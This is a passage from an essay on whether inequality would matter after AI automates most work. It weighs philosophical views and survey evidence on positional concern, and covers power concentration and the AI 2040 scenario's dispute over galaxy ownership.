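A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, chooses no tax because, with these numbers, taxes take more welfare from Chloe than they give the others. Utilitarians often do favour redistributing money, because a dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. But they would also accept Ben's ruin during the transition if others gained more than he lost and nothing better was possible.

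Someone who gives priority to the worst off counts Ana's gains more heavily. Parfit compares this to breathing at high altitude. People high on a mountain would struggle to breathe just as much if nobody lived below them. Likewise, Ana's gains matter more because she has little, not because Chloe has more.

The view doesn't specify how much more gains to the worse off matter, though researchers have tried to estimate this with surveys. If the value of an extra unit is inversely proportional to the welfare of the person who gets it, the best option is the one with the highest product of the three welfare levels. The products are 12,000 with no tax, 16,000 with the moderate tax and 16,456 with the high tax, so the high tax is narrowly the best. If the worse off had less priority, the moderate tax would be best. As Temkin points out, the same view would justify a vast increase in inequality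 if that were the only way to make the worst off slightly better off.

On the sufficiency view, all that matters is whether everyone has enough. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt defends this view in *On Inequality*, where he writes that differences in wealth would be "of no special or deliberate concern" in a society where nobody was short of money. He would object to the untaxed outcome, in which Ana has too little, but not to the gap that remains under the moderate tax.

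What counts as enough is hard to settle. *Is Harry Frankfurt’s ‘Doctrine of Sufficiency’ Sufficient?* (2016) argues that Frankfurt's original case for the doctrine has critical problems. It describes his standard as reasonable contentment, which can vary with a person's aims and circumstances. That standard doesn't depend on what other people have.

Alexander's moon would presumably be enough for anyone. But the target in his arithmetic is lower: keeping people as well off as they are today, which would leave poor people poor. The sufficiency view also gives people little reason to want the boom for themselves if they already have enough, whereas a utilitarian would welcome every further gain, even if all of it went to Chloe.

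## The view that the gap matters because of fairness and power

On a third view, what matters most is how Chloe came to earn $840,000 and what the money lets her do to Ana and Ben. A table of incomes doesn't show either, though it is enough for people who judge the AI boom only by relative position or only by absolute welfare. Someone who holds the third view doesn't mind ranking below Chloe or inequality as such, but she would object if Chloe had got rich by rigging a sale of public assets, or if Chloe could now decide whether Ana has an income at all.

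### Fair inequality

The psychologists Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom make the case about fairness in *Why people prefer unequal societies* (2017), starting from two findings that seem to conflict. In laboratory experiments, people usually divide money or treats equally between strangers, and even young children dislike unequal shares. But when researchers ask people to describe an ideal society, most describe one in which some people are considerably richer than others.

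Starmans and her colleagues explain the conflict by pointing out that most of the laboratory experiments don't separate equality from fairness. The strangers are equally deserving, so the equal split is also the fair one. In one experiment that does separate the two, children aged six to eight divided erasers between two boys who had cleaned their room. When the number of erasers was odd, the children tended to throw the last one away rather than give one boy more. But when they heard that one boy had done more of the work, they gave him the extra eraser. Children also accept unequal shares if an impartial procedure, such as a fair spinner, decides who gets more.

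"Why people prefer unequal societies" concludes that people prefer fair inequality to unfair equality, and that there is no evidence that inequality itself bothers them. The second claim is harder to accept than the first. The children who threw away an eraser rather than give one boy more than the other were levelling down, making one boy worse off and helping nobody. They may have done it because an unexplained gap seemed unfair, or because they disliked gaps and accepted them only for a good reason. In both cases a gap needs a justification, and AI could remove the usual justifications.

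The most common justification for wealth gaps is that rich people worked harder or had more talent. If AI did all the work, wealth would depend on what people or their families owned when AI took over the work. For example, two nurses might work equally hard, earn the same salary and each save $25,000. One buys shares, and the other spends the money on care for her father. If share prices then rise a hundredfold, the first nurse has $2.5 million to leave to her children, and the second has none of that money left to pass on, though neither nurse's children did anything to earn the difference.

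The founders of AI companies may have earned their stakes through effort and risk, but that wouldn't justify their great-grandchildren's wealth. Defenders of AI fortunes could also compare the boom to a lottery, since people accept unequal results from a fair draw, but a fair lottery gives everyone a ticket, and many Americans own no shares. If nobody's work were needed anymore, defenders also couldn't argue that people need the prospect of wealth to make them work.

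If people judge wealth in this way, Trammell and Patel may be right that redistribution would become easier. Some voters now oppose high taxes on the rich because they hope to become rich themselves, and they would lose that hope too. Whether their votes would still change anything depends on who holds power.

### What people lose when nobody needs their work

Rudolf Laine makes the argument about power in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. He assumes that AI can do almost all paid work better, faster or more cheaply than people, and asks what money could buy and why governments would look after their citizens.

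Money can easily buy factories today, but it often can't buy exceptional talent. Brilliant people are rare and hard to recognise, and many care more about their own projects than about pay. This gives outsiders a chance, as when the Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane. If AIs could do the work of researchers, anyone who could pay for the computer chips could hire one, and its owner could make as many copies as the chips allowed. An investment fund could start hundreds of companies run by AIs without finding any human founders. Money would then buy results more reliably than it does now, and people without it would lose their best way of competing with those who had it.

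Laine shares Alexander's worry that governments would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they didn't need. He compares modern states with feudal lords, who had no use for educated workers and did well by taking as much as they could from illiterate peasants. In an automated economy, rulers would gain little even from exploiting people. Strikes wouldn't halt production, and a ruler with an army of machines wouldn't have to worry about soldiers refusing orders. States that spent less on their citizens and more on AI might also overtake the others.

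Even if a government paid everyone a generous basic income, Laine argues, people living on it would depend on kindness, and not on the self-interest that Adam Smith said leads the butcher to provide our dinner. He considers democracy their best protection, though by his count only about 13 percent of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy. *How to make the future better* suggests that this protection could fail, because even democracies could become autocratic once they no longer needed human labour for their economies or armies. It recommends developing AGI through a multilateral project, or giving democracies other than the United States a larger role in making computer chips.

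Laine later added a note because many readers thought he was mainly worried about the gap between rich and poor. He is more worried that ordinary people will lose their influence over society, and that society will stop changing because nobody outside the elite can rise. In his best case, the future resembles a richer, more unequal Norway that barely changes, where everyone lives well and AI provides the wealth that oil provides Norway.

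This loss of influence could happen even if incomes were equal. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". If up to five companies each ran a million copies of their best few AI systems, he said, about ten minds would decide almost everything. The people directing those minds might be the richest in the world, or they might be officials or generals with ordinary salaries. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* applies a similar argument to countries. The better AI goes for the countries that make it, the more it could disrupt the others, whose citizens might become permanently irrelevant.

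LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) offers a historical objection. Karl Marx also saw real trends in a new kind of economy, including falling wages and growing concentrations of capital and power, and predicted a crisis. Since then wages have risen enormously, inequality has fallen and political power has spread. LawAI credits liberal institutions, such as property rights and democratic government, which had helped to create industry. This is encouraging, but industrial economies always needed workers, who could go on strike, so industrial history can't show how well those institutions would work without that threat.

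*Against the permanent underclass* raises a different doubt, about whether the owners could keep their position. They would depend on others to protect their property, maintain a monopoly on violence and keep the computers running. If those others decided to stop, the owners' legal rights would be worth little. This dependence makes a permanent class of owners less likely, but it does little to help Ana, because guards who replaced the owners would have no more need for her work than the owners did.

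### The dispute over *AI 2040*

In July 2026, a dispute began over whether a lasting gap would be acceptable even if these dangers never materialised. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the release on 9 July of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that the group describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the scenario's economy in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Once AI can do most office work, governments pay everyone a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

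The controversial part is the epilogue, in which humanity settles space and people receive claims to resources there, which they can sell. Because buyers can pay with assets on Earth, some people end up owning galaxies that first belonged to others, and the distribution of wealth from before AGI becomes permanent property rights across the universe. The epilogue presents the resulting underclass, whose members are rich by 2026 standards, as a tolerable flaw in an otherwise wonderful future. Alexander says the team left this out of the main text because they feared that policymakers in Washington would find galaxy auctions too strange.

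The scenario offers an answer to Laine's worry about security. A supplement suggests that every probe sent to another star should carry "a nightwatchman ASI", a superintelligence that would stop settlers from seizing what belongs to others. Poor owners wouldn't need bargaining power because the machine would protect their property. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the proposal and identifies serious risks. Each nightwatchman would have to be stronger than anyone else in its star system, a bad set of rules could last forever, and a bug in a shared design could endanger every colony at once. The essay's contributors would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the machines would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

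One critic of the epilogue would be grateful to live in the world of *AI 2040* and sees at least a 95 percent chance that the real future will be worse. But the critic thinks calling the gap tolerable makes such a gap more likely, because policymakers read these documents and may remember only the claim that a permanent underclass is fine.

The critic's main argument is that the gap would be in years of life. Staying alive, or running a mind on a computer, uses energy, and the universe has a limited supply of usable energy. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much of it as one, so their owner could live about a thousand times as long. Luxuries are different because each extra one usually adds less satisfaction. If satisfaction from luxuries grew with the logarithm of a person's resources, every tenfold increase would add the same amount, and the owner of a thousand galaxies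 would be only three such steps ahead of someone with one.

The fact that poorer people would die sooner is a good reason to give them more, but it is an argument about absolute welfare. Someone with one galaxy would die just as early if nobody owned the others. The gap matters only because the extra galaxies could have gone to her, and anyone who gives priority to the worst off would already want that. The critic's separate complaint about fairness is that some people would die a thousand times sooner than others because of how wealth happened to be distributed in the decade when AGI arrived.

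The critic also warns about incentives before AGI arrives. If people expect to keep forever whatever they hold at that moment, they have a reason to gamble, cut corners and fight safety rules that might delay their reward. The supplement contains a similar warning that people who expect bargaining power to decide how the future is divided will compete for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. The critic expects people to manipulate any scheme like the one proposed in the epilogue, which would set aside 10 percent of resources for those who behaved altruistically. Alexander's joke about the moon is a partial answer, since nobody needs to cheat for a slightly bigger moon, but it works less well if a bigger moon means a longer life.

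### Shares that nobody can sell

The critic accepts that voters are unlikely to support massive redistribution and proposes two ways to avoid a permanent underclass without it. One is to give everyone a share of space and forbid them to sell it, borrow against it or lease it for thousands of years. The law already stops people from selling their organs or their future Social Security benefits. The critic contrasts this plan with what happened in Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy.

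The other proposal is to hand out only nearby resources now and decide about the rest later. People might first divide up everything within 1,000 light-years, then distribute each further 1,000-light-year-thick shell through a new contest or civic process. If stars were evenly spread, the first round would cover only a thousandth of the resources within 10,000 light-years, so later generations could correct most of its mistakes.

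One objection to the ban on sales is that it prevents trades that would benefit both sides. A person who wants a concert hall on Earth more than a distant star couldn't trade the star for the hall. Defenders of the ban reply that nobody may sell herself into slavery either, however willingly. But a person who sells a star may still have others, so the comparison is strong only if the sale would deprive her of most of her life. A limit on how much people could sell might prevent such a loss and still allow some trade.

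The ban would also be hard to define. The critic imagines owners mining their share and sending the output to Earth, where they could presumably sell it. But selling the next million years of output in advance would effectively be selling the share, so the law would have to restrict such contracts too.

Perhaps few people would sell. One reader of *AI 2040* argues that if everyone received about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. The comparison with Russia partly supports this, since many Russians sold their vouchers when they were short of money, whereas people in *AI 2040* receive a large dividend every year. If the reader is right, the ban is less necessary and the epilogue's forecast of extreme concentration is less plausible.

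Another weakness of open rounds of distribution is that people could win larger shares by copying themselves or raising huge numbers of loyal descendants. The critic suggests counting a person's copies as one person, and says that forcing children to share their parents' aims would violate the children's rights. The first rule might work for exact copies, but officials would find it much harder to tell forced loyalty from an ordinary upbringing.

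Some readers object even to equal shares, because many owners might use their part of the universe to preserve a rigid ideology. A believer could instruct an AI to keep her faithful forever, and her neighbours might do the same to prove their loyalty. Dividing resources evenly would not prevent this kind of permanent lock-in, though it would prevent another kind.

An *AI 2040* author, replying to a reader with a different complaint, said that the epilogue was meant to make possible solutions concrete and that in practice people should mostly hand such problems to AIs. The author conceded that making AIs philosophically competent enough may be very difficult. There is also no guarantee that they would favour the poor. In his earlier Astral Codex Ten essay on wealth after AI, Alexander considers the possibility that superintelligences might gradually level out human fortunes after letting the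 rich enjoy their status for a generation or two. He isn't optimistic, because AI companies would first have to tell their systems to use their own moral judgement.

As Zvi pointed out, the whole dispute also depends on the assumption that people would keep their property. *On owning galaxies* blames this assumption on "a huge lack of imagination" and treats human extinction as a far more natural worry than who will own which galaxy.

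### A gap that is fair, secure and gives no power

One version of the boom has none of these problems. In it, Chloe won her fortune in a contest open to everyone on equal terms. Nobody can take away Ana's or Ben's income, and Chloe can't use her money to influence elections, courts or other people's lives. The table compares this future with three others. In the last one, a government that nobody can remove pays Ana, Ben and Chloe $80,000 each.

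| Future | Would people with a strong positional concern object? | Would people who care only about absolute welfare object? | Would people who care about fairness and power object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap is fair and secure, and gives Chloe no power | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe got rich by rigging a sale | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chloe can stop Ana's and Ben's incomes | Yes | Only if she might do it | Yes |
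| Incomes are equal, but nobody can remove the government | No | Only if it might stop paying | Yes |

In the first future, Ben still earns a quarter of the average, so he still feels worse off if he compares himself with it strongly enough. Someone who cares only about fairness and power has no remaining objection. She would object to the incomes after the rigged sale, whereas people who care only about absolute welfare would not, though they may want to discourage future fraud.

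Power is harder to separate from absolute welfare, because a person who can stop Ana's income might do so. Before the boom, Ana earned $20,000 for work that her employer needed. If her new $40,000 is a payment that Chloe can end permanently, and there is a 5 percent chance each year that she will, then Ana's expected income after *t* years is

$40,000 × 0.95^*t*.

This falls below her old wage after about 14 years. If she would have kept her old job that long, someone who cares only about absolute welfare could reject the boom without thinking about fairness.

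The two views differ when Chloe would never use her power. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By the same reasoning, Ana has a complaint even if her payments always arrive, since she must hope that Chloe stays kind and may take care not to offend her. People who care only about absolute welfare would count any anxiety this causes Ana, but not her dependence on Chloe.

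Preventing a very large gap from giving the rich power might be almost impossible. If Laine is right, money after AGI would buy research, persuasion and security more easily than it does now. Preventing Chloe from turning wealth into control could require limits on political spending, along with public oversight of the AI systems that police forces and armies use, but these measures could leave her income untouched. A tax that halved her income would narrow the gap but might do nothing about a general who commanded those AI systems. A voter who objects to concentrated power could therefore reject the boom as it stands but accept the same incomes if these measures were in place.

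## Whether people would give up income to rank higher

Limits on what Chloe could do with her money would not satisfy a voter who cares strongly about relative position. Researchers have tried for nearly three decades to find out how common this concern is, mostly with two-worlds questions.

### The original question

In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), a survey that became a model for later studies, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked students, faculty and staff at Harvard to choose between two worlds. In the first, they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first, giving up half their possible income to earn more than others.

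Moving from the first world to the second doubles the respondent's income and multiplies everyone else's by eight, as the AI boom does to Ben's income and the average income. In the linear model of comparison, choosing the first world implies a *g* above 50/175, or about 0.29. That is well above one seventh, the level at which the boom starts to hurt Ben, so respondents who fit the model and chose the first world would vote against the boom.

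How much people cared about rank varied greatly between goods. According to the extracts in Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, Solnick and Hemenway's respondents cared most about rank in attractiveness and intelligence, and least about rank in holiday time. They chose rank more often for a child than for themselves. In Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 survey, health and safety were among the goods for which rank mattered least.

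Students and staff at one university are a poor sample of the public. *Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) reports an online survey from December 2022 that put similar questions to 1,552 people across Germany. Respondents chose between earning 3,000 euros a month while others earned 2,000 and earning 4,000 while others earned 6,000, or said they had no preference. They were told that prices were the same in both worlds and that "others" meant average people in society.

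For income, 32.8 percent chose the higher-ranking world, compared with 25.3 percent for working hours and 16.4 percent for debt. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose the higher rank than the better absolute result. Anyone who chose 3,000 euros gave up 1,000 euros to make others 4,000 euros poorer, which implies a *g* above 1,000/4,000, or 0.25. The other respondents could still have a *g* between one seventh and 0.25, so on this model at least about a third of Germans would be worse off after the boom if they were in Ben's position.

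### Rank or equality

The German question shares a flaw with the original. In both, the world where the respondent ranks higher also has the smaller income gap. The gap is 1,000 euros instead of 2,000 in the German question, and $25,000 instead of $100,000 in Solnick and Hemenway's. Someone who dislikes large gaps, and has no wish to be on top, might choose that world because no equal one is available.

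The economist Jérémy Celse raised this objection in *Is the positional bias an artefact?* (2012), which repeated Solnick and Hemenway's survey with an added option in which everyone had the same. Most respondents chose equality over rank, and Celse concluded that the original finding was an artefact of the question. *Keeping up with the Joneses* (2021), which he wrote with colleagues, found that most participants also made egalitarian choices about health.

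Other researchers have found equality popular, but not always with a majority. In *Greed and Social Preferences*, Macko (2025) asked 137 people to choose between equality, having more than others and having the largest absolute amount for each of 11 goods. For income, 54 chose equality, 51 chose to have more than others and 32 chose the largest amount. The participants came from an online platform and were 29 years old on average, and Macko warns that the study was exploratory and that some of its results may be due to chance. Its results agree with the older surveys about which goods are positional. For sleep, 80 people chose the largest absolute amount and only 20 chose to have more than others.

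A larger survey supports the same conclusion. In *With whom, and about what, do we compare?*, Mageli, Mannberg and Heen (2021) analysed answers from 2,018 people, most of them in Europe. They told respondents to choose the world in which they themselves would feel most satisfied, not the best society overall. The table gives the monthly incomes in each world and the share of respondents who chose it.

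| World | Your income | Others' average income | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most income | $6,300 | $7,900 | 27% |
| Higher rank | $5,100 | $4,300 | 24% |
| Equality | $5,100 | $5,100 | 39% |
| Worse on both counts | $5,100 | $7,900 | 3% |
| No preference | | | 7% |

The respondent has the same income in the equal world as in the higher-ranking one, and others have $800 more, so choosing the equal world over the higher-ranking one could be an act of kindness. But everyone is better off still in the world with the most income, where the respondent has $1,200 more than in the equal world and the average person has $2,800 more. Even so, 39 percent of respondents chose the equal world. Together with those who chose rank, 63 percent rejected the world in which everybody was richest.

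Many of the people who chose equality may have disliked being behind without enjoying being ahead. Suppose a person's satisfaction is her income minus a fraction *a* of the amount by which the average exceeds it. The higher-ranking and equal worlds are then equally good for her, and she can choose the equal one out of kindness. She prefers the equal world to the richest one if *a* is above 0.75 (1,200/1,600). Ben earns the average before the boom. The boom raises his income by $40,000 but leaves him $240,000 below the new average, so it makes him worse off if *a* is above one sixth. People who chose equality for this reason would therefore vote against the boom too.

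Celse's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that half the population craves status. But it doesn't support the view that only absolute welfare counts, because someone who gives up income for equality isn't choosing by absolute welfare either.

The German survey partly answers Celse. Behringer and colleagues also asked people how much they compared themselves with others and averaged each person's answers on a scale from 1 to 7. With each additional point, people were 3.7 percentage points more likely to choose the higher-ranking world for income. The link was about as strong for a child's IQ and much weaker for working hours and debt, where fewer people had chosen rank. The link hardly changed when the researchers controlled for income satisfaction, work ethic and views on growth and the environment.

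We would expect this if the answers reflected a concern about relative position. But the average respondent scored only 3.0 on the scale. If the effect is the same at every point, someone with the lowest possible score, 1, would still have about a 25 percent chance of choosing the higher-ranking world, compared with 33 percent for the average person. Either people underreport how much they compare themselves with others, which is likely enough, or most of these answers have some other source. People who hate being behind must also compare themselves with others to notice that they are behind, so we can't use the link to tell them apart from people who want to be ahead.

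Supporters of the conservative CDU/CSU were 12 percentage points more likely to choose the higher-ranking world for income than people with no party preference. Supporters of the Left Party were somewhat less likely to choose it, though that difference could be due to chance. If a wish for equality explained most of the answers, the pattern would probably have been reversed. Still, the survey had no equal option, so nobody knows how many of the 32.8 percent would have chosen it.

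### Rank among the poor

In the linear model, Ana is the first person to lose from the boom. The model assumes that she cares as much as Ben and Chloe do about how she compares with others, but a survey in Ethiopia gives reason to doubt that.

Akay, Andersson and colleagues (2014), in *Positional Concerns among the Poor*, interviewed 260 residents of Addis Ababa, whose households had about $3.79 a day per person after adjusting for local prices. Their method estimates how strong each person's concern is, instead of only counting how many people pass a single threshold. A respondent first chose between earning 640 birr a month while her friends earned 720, and earning 616 while they earned 480. The second option pays her 24 birr less and her friends 240 less, so she should take it only if her *g* is above 0.1. If she took it, the interviewer lowered her income in that option by another 24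 birr and asked again. She faced up to six choices, and in the sixth she should take the option only if her *g* was above 0.6.

Almost two-thirds of respondents refused at the first step. The interviewers repeated the exercise using neighbours, relatives, colleagues, people of the same age and everyone else in the city as comparison groups, and got much the same result each time. After accounting for personal characteristics, the average *g* was statistically indistinguishable from zero for every group except people of the same age, where it was still low. For contrast, Mageli and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that about 45 percent of the benefit of a higher income comes from the improvement in relative income.

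If people in Ana's position have a *g* below 0.1, most of them gain from the boom or lose very little. However, poverty may not be the reason their *g* is low. Akay and colleagues point out that people in poor countries often rely on relatives and neighbours for help in hard times, so a richer neighbour can be useful. A poor person in a rich country may have no such arrangement with the people she compares herself with, and Ana has none with Chloe.

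### Satisfaction with real incomes

Several studies avoid hypothetical choices by measuring how satisfied people are when others around them really do earn more.

In *Neighbors as Negatives* (2004), the economist Erzo Luttmer used two rounds of a US survey, from 1987–88 and 1992–94, in which people rated their happiness from 1 to 7. He matched the answers of married and cohabiting people to average earnings in their area. An area had about 144,000 inhabitants on average, so "neighbours" here means something like people in the same town.

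Rich areas differ from poor ones in many other ways, which makes a simple comparison unreliable. Luttmer therefore predicted each area's earnings from its mix of industries and occupations and from national pay in those jobs, excluding data from the area's own state. This removes the effect of local events, such as a new factory or a badly run council, that might change both pay and happiness.

He found that people with the same income were less happy where others earned more. In his main analysis, the coefficient was −0.208 for the logarithm of local earnings and 0.121 for the logarithm of household income. The household income coefficient is probably too low, because people report their income inaccurately and the analysis counts the value of their home separately. When he corrected for this, the coefficients became −0.279 for local earnings and 0.365 for household income. The table converts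 them into points on the seven-point scale.

| | Main analysis | Corrected for misreported income |
|---|---|---|
| Own household income doubles | +0.08 | +0.25 |
| Local earnings double | −0.14 | −0.19 |
| Both double | −0.06 | +0.06 |

None of these effects is large. Being unemployed lowered happiness by about 0.35 points in the corrected analysis. But higher local earnings lower a person's happiness nearly as much as higher earnings of their own raise it, so growth that everyone shares would leave people only slightly happier, if at all. The difference between the two corrected coefficients is too small to be statistically reliable.

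Luttmer tested whether people in richer areas only set a higher standard for calling themselves happy. They also reported more worries about paying bills and more arguments with their spouses about money, and these answers depend less on such a standard. Another possible explanation was that rich neighbours drive up the price of housing, but renters and homeowners showed similar effects. The effect was much stronger among people who socialised with a neighbour at least once a month, with a coefficient of −0.314 against −0.121 for the rest. Seeing friends from outside the neighbourhood made no such difference. This is good evidence that comparison with neighbours contributes to the effect, though people choose how often to see their neighbours.

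*Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) complicates this result by using US Gallup data to separate income in a person's ZIP code from income in the wider metropolitan area. Well-being is higher in richer ZIP codes but lower in richer metropolitan areas. The paper lists several ways in which other people's income can matter, including better public services, higher living costs and hopes for one's own future income. Rich neighbours may pay for a good local park, for example, a benefit that Luttmer's study would mostly miss because it used larger areas. Distant AI owners might raise land prices without funding local amenities such as parks.

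Experiments and sudden changes in what people know give clearer evidence of cause and effect. After a website published the pay of every University of California employee, Card, Mas and colleagues told a random subset of employees about the site and then surveyed everyone (*Inequality at Work*, 2012). They found that the message doubled the share of employees who used the site, and that most of the new users looked up colleagues in their own department.

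Among people paid less than the median for their unit and occupation, those who received the message were less satisfied with their pay and job, and more likely to be looking for a new one. The message did not make people above the median more satisfied. This asymmetry fits the dislike of being behind that could explain the popularity of equal worlds, but not the linear model, in which being ahead is as pleasant as being behind is unpleasant. Card and colleagues also found that a person's rank mattered more than the size of the pay difference.

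Comparison may not be the whole explanation. Someone who learns that a colleague in the same job earns more may conclude that her employer is treating her unfairly, or that she could get a rise by threatening to leave. Ben couldn't draw either conclusion from Chloe's fortune, because they don't do the same job for the same employer.

Norway's tax records had long been public, but in 2001 newspapers put them online, where anyone could look up a friend's or neighbour's income in seconds. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) compares surveys from before and after the change. The gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians grew by 29 percent, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 percent. The websites didn't make incomes more unequal, so the visibility of the differences must have mattered. Part of the effect could have come from how people treated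 others once they knew their incomes, not only from private comparison.

### Paying to make others poorer

Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald ran a laboratory experiment with real money for *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001). Participants earned money by betting, and the experimenters gave some of them an arbitrary advantage. Each participant could then pay to anonymously destroy, or "burn", other people's money, at a price of up to a quarter of the amount destroyed.

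Nearly two in three participants paid to burn other people's money, and they burned more of the richer participants' winnings, as positional concern would predict. But this much destruction is hard to explain with the linear model. If Ben is in a room with three others, burning $1 of one person's money lowers the others' average by only 33 cents. Under the model, he should pay 25 cents to do this only if his *g* is above 0.75, and two-thirds of the German respondents did not show a *g* of even 0.25.

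Anger at an unfair advantage is a more likely explanation. Participants who had received no advantage mainly burned the money of those who had, whereas the advantaged burned the money of rich and poor alike, perhaps because they expected to lose their own. The experiment also gave participants little to do except destroy each other's money. It shows that some people will pay to narrow a gap even when nobody gains from it, which is levelling down in practice, but it can't show that they would do so if the winners had earned their money. The sums were also much smaller than the $40,000 a year that voting down the boom would cost Ben, since participants were burning each other's winnings from an afternoon in a laboratory.

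### The Easterlin paradox

If people cared only about relative position, economic growth could never make a whole country happier. The American economist Richard Easterlin argued in 1974 that it largely hadn't. Within a country, richer people report being happier than poorer people, but average happiness doesn't seem to rise as the country gets richer. This is known as the Easterlin paradox.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed the second half in 2008. Using data from many more countries, they found that people in rich countries were more satisfied than people in poor ones, by about as much as the differences between richer and poorer people within countries would predict. They also found that satisfaction had generally risen with economic growth. They accepted that the United States was an exception, since Americans had become much richer but no happier. Easterlin replied that happiness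 rises and falls with booms and recessions, so the trend has to be measured over a long period. He argued that over ten years or more, countries that grew faster did not gain more happiness.

The dispute is unsettled, partly because the two sides choose different countries and periods, and because small changes in survey wording can hide or create a trend. A less surprising explanation for the American case is that much of the growth went to people at the top, so the typical American's income grew less than the average.

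Even if Easterlin is right about the trend, comparison with others may not be the cause. In the linear model, growth that gives everyone the same extra income leaves people no happier only if *g* equals 1, and most respondents' choices imply a much lower value. People may instead get used to a higher income, as Ben Thompson got used to flying. Or, as Luttmer notes, people may judge their happiness against other people's when asked how happy they are. If everyone became happier together, the average answer might not change.

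The Easterlin paradox is less relevant to the AI boom than it seems, because it concerns growth in which most incomes rise together. If the gains from AI were concentrated among a few people, Ben would be left far behind the average. Someone who accepts Stevenson and Wolfers's account could still expect him to be unhappy about that gap.

### From a colleague's pay to an AI fortune

Positional concern in the strict sense, giving up income to rank higher, seems to be common but not universal. When equality is an option, between a quarter and a little over a third of respondents choose rank, and a somewhat larger group gives up the same income for equality. In the surveys that imply a threshold, respondents who choose rank have a *g* of at least a quarter to a third, easily enough to make Ben oppose the boom. The satisfaction studies also indicate that other people's income matters, but they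 can't show how much of this comes from wanting to be ahead.

These results come from modest differences in earnings between areas. In Luttmer's sample, an area one standard deviation above average was about 30 percent richer than the average area. An eightfold rise in the average is about eight standard deviations. Suppose his corrected coefficients still applied to a rise that large, and Ben compared himself with the national average as strongly as people do with their town. The boom would then lower Ben's happiness by about 0.33 points on the seven-point scale, even after counting his doubled income. If Ben compared himself only with neighbours whose incomes had also doubled, he would gain 0.06 points.

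The second assumption is probably closer to everyday life. Akay and colleagues cite a survey of 18 European countries in which 36 percent of people said they mainly compared their income with colleagues' incomes, 15 percent with friends' and 6 percent with family members'. Another 36 percent said they didn't compare incomes at all. In a survey in rural China, only 11 percent compared themselves with anyone outside their village. Hardly anyone in either survey seems to have been comparing themselves with billionaires.

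The two-worlds questions also describe a different kind of inequality from the one after the boom. A German respondent who reads that she will earn 4,000 euros while others earn 6,000 will picture herself below most of the people she meets. After the boom, only Chloe's income would raise the average. If rank matters more than the size of the difference, as Card and colleagues found, Ben loses little, and he may have less reason to be upset than a typical University of California employee who learns that half her department earns more than she does.

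Mageli and colleagues expected people to compete most with those close to them but found the opposite. When "others" meant the average person in society, 38 percent of respondents chose the higher rank in income. The share was 20 percent when "others" meant colleagues and 16 percent when it meant friends, and more people then chose equality. Respondents may have been reluctant to wish their friends poorer, but they would not feel that reluctance toward the owner of an AI company. So people may think about distant owners less often than about colleagues but have fewer scruples about wanting them to be poorer, and a vote on the AI boom would make people think about those owners.

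People may also mind others' gains less when they hope to rise themselves. The economist Albert Hirschman compared growth to a traffic jam in a tunnel, where drivers in a stationary lane are glad at first when the next lane starts to move, because they expect to move soon too. Akay and colleagues mention this as one explanation for studies in which people in poorer countries are happier when others do well. If AI ended people's chances of rising through work, Ben could no longer take Chloe's success as a sign that his turn was coming. Surveys from economies where people can still get ahead may therefore understate how much people would resent a gap they could never close.

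The gains may also be ones that people don't compare with other people's. Respondents mostly care less about being ahead in health, safety and sleep than in income. Ana could find it easier to accept a future in which AI cured her illness than one in which it doubled her pay, even if Chloe got better treatment than she did.

The local results are weak evidence that people would turn down a large gain just because a few distant owners gained far more. They are better evidence that people would mind if the new rich lived nearby, took over their workplaces or appeared constantly on their phones. No study has offered respondents a choice close to the real one, in which most people's incomes double together while a few fortunes grow vastly more.

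## What people object to when they choose between unequal societies

Someone who turns down the richer world in a two-worlds question may hate being behind, worry about the poor, resent the rich or expect an unequal country to be violent. Some of these objections count more than others against the AI boom, which leaves Ana with twice her old income. To separate them, researchers have to vary the incomes of the poor, the middle and the rich independently, or change the reason for the gap.

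### What Americans would give up for a more equal society

In *Measuring Preferences for Income Equality and Income Mobility*, Lara and Shores report a choice experiment on 1,249 American adults in 2021. Each respondent made four choices between pairs of imaginary future societies. The descriptions gave the average income of each society's poorest fifth, middle three-fifths and richest fifth, and its mobility, meaning the percentage of children born into the poorest fifth who leave it as adults. Respondents could also see the average income of the whole society and the ratio of the richest fifth's income to the poorest fifth's. If the richest fifth earns $163,000 and the poorest fifth $15,000, the ratio is about 11.

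A computer drew the three incomes and the mobility figure at random. This solves a problem with ordinary polls, in which people who say they want less inequality may really want something they think comes with it, such as a richer country or better chances for poor children. Others may like equality but say they oppose it because they think it makes everyone poorer. Respondents in the experiment didn't have to guess at these links, because each description stated the average income and the mobility figure. A society with a small income gap could have high or low mobility.

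Lara and Shores estimated from these choices that the average respondent would give up $2,744 in average income to cut the ratio of top to bottom incomes by one unit, and $1,228 to raise mobility by one percentage point.

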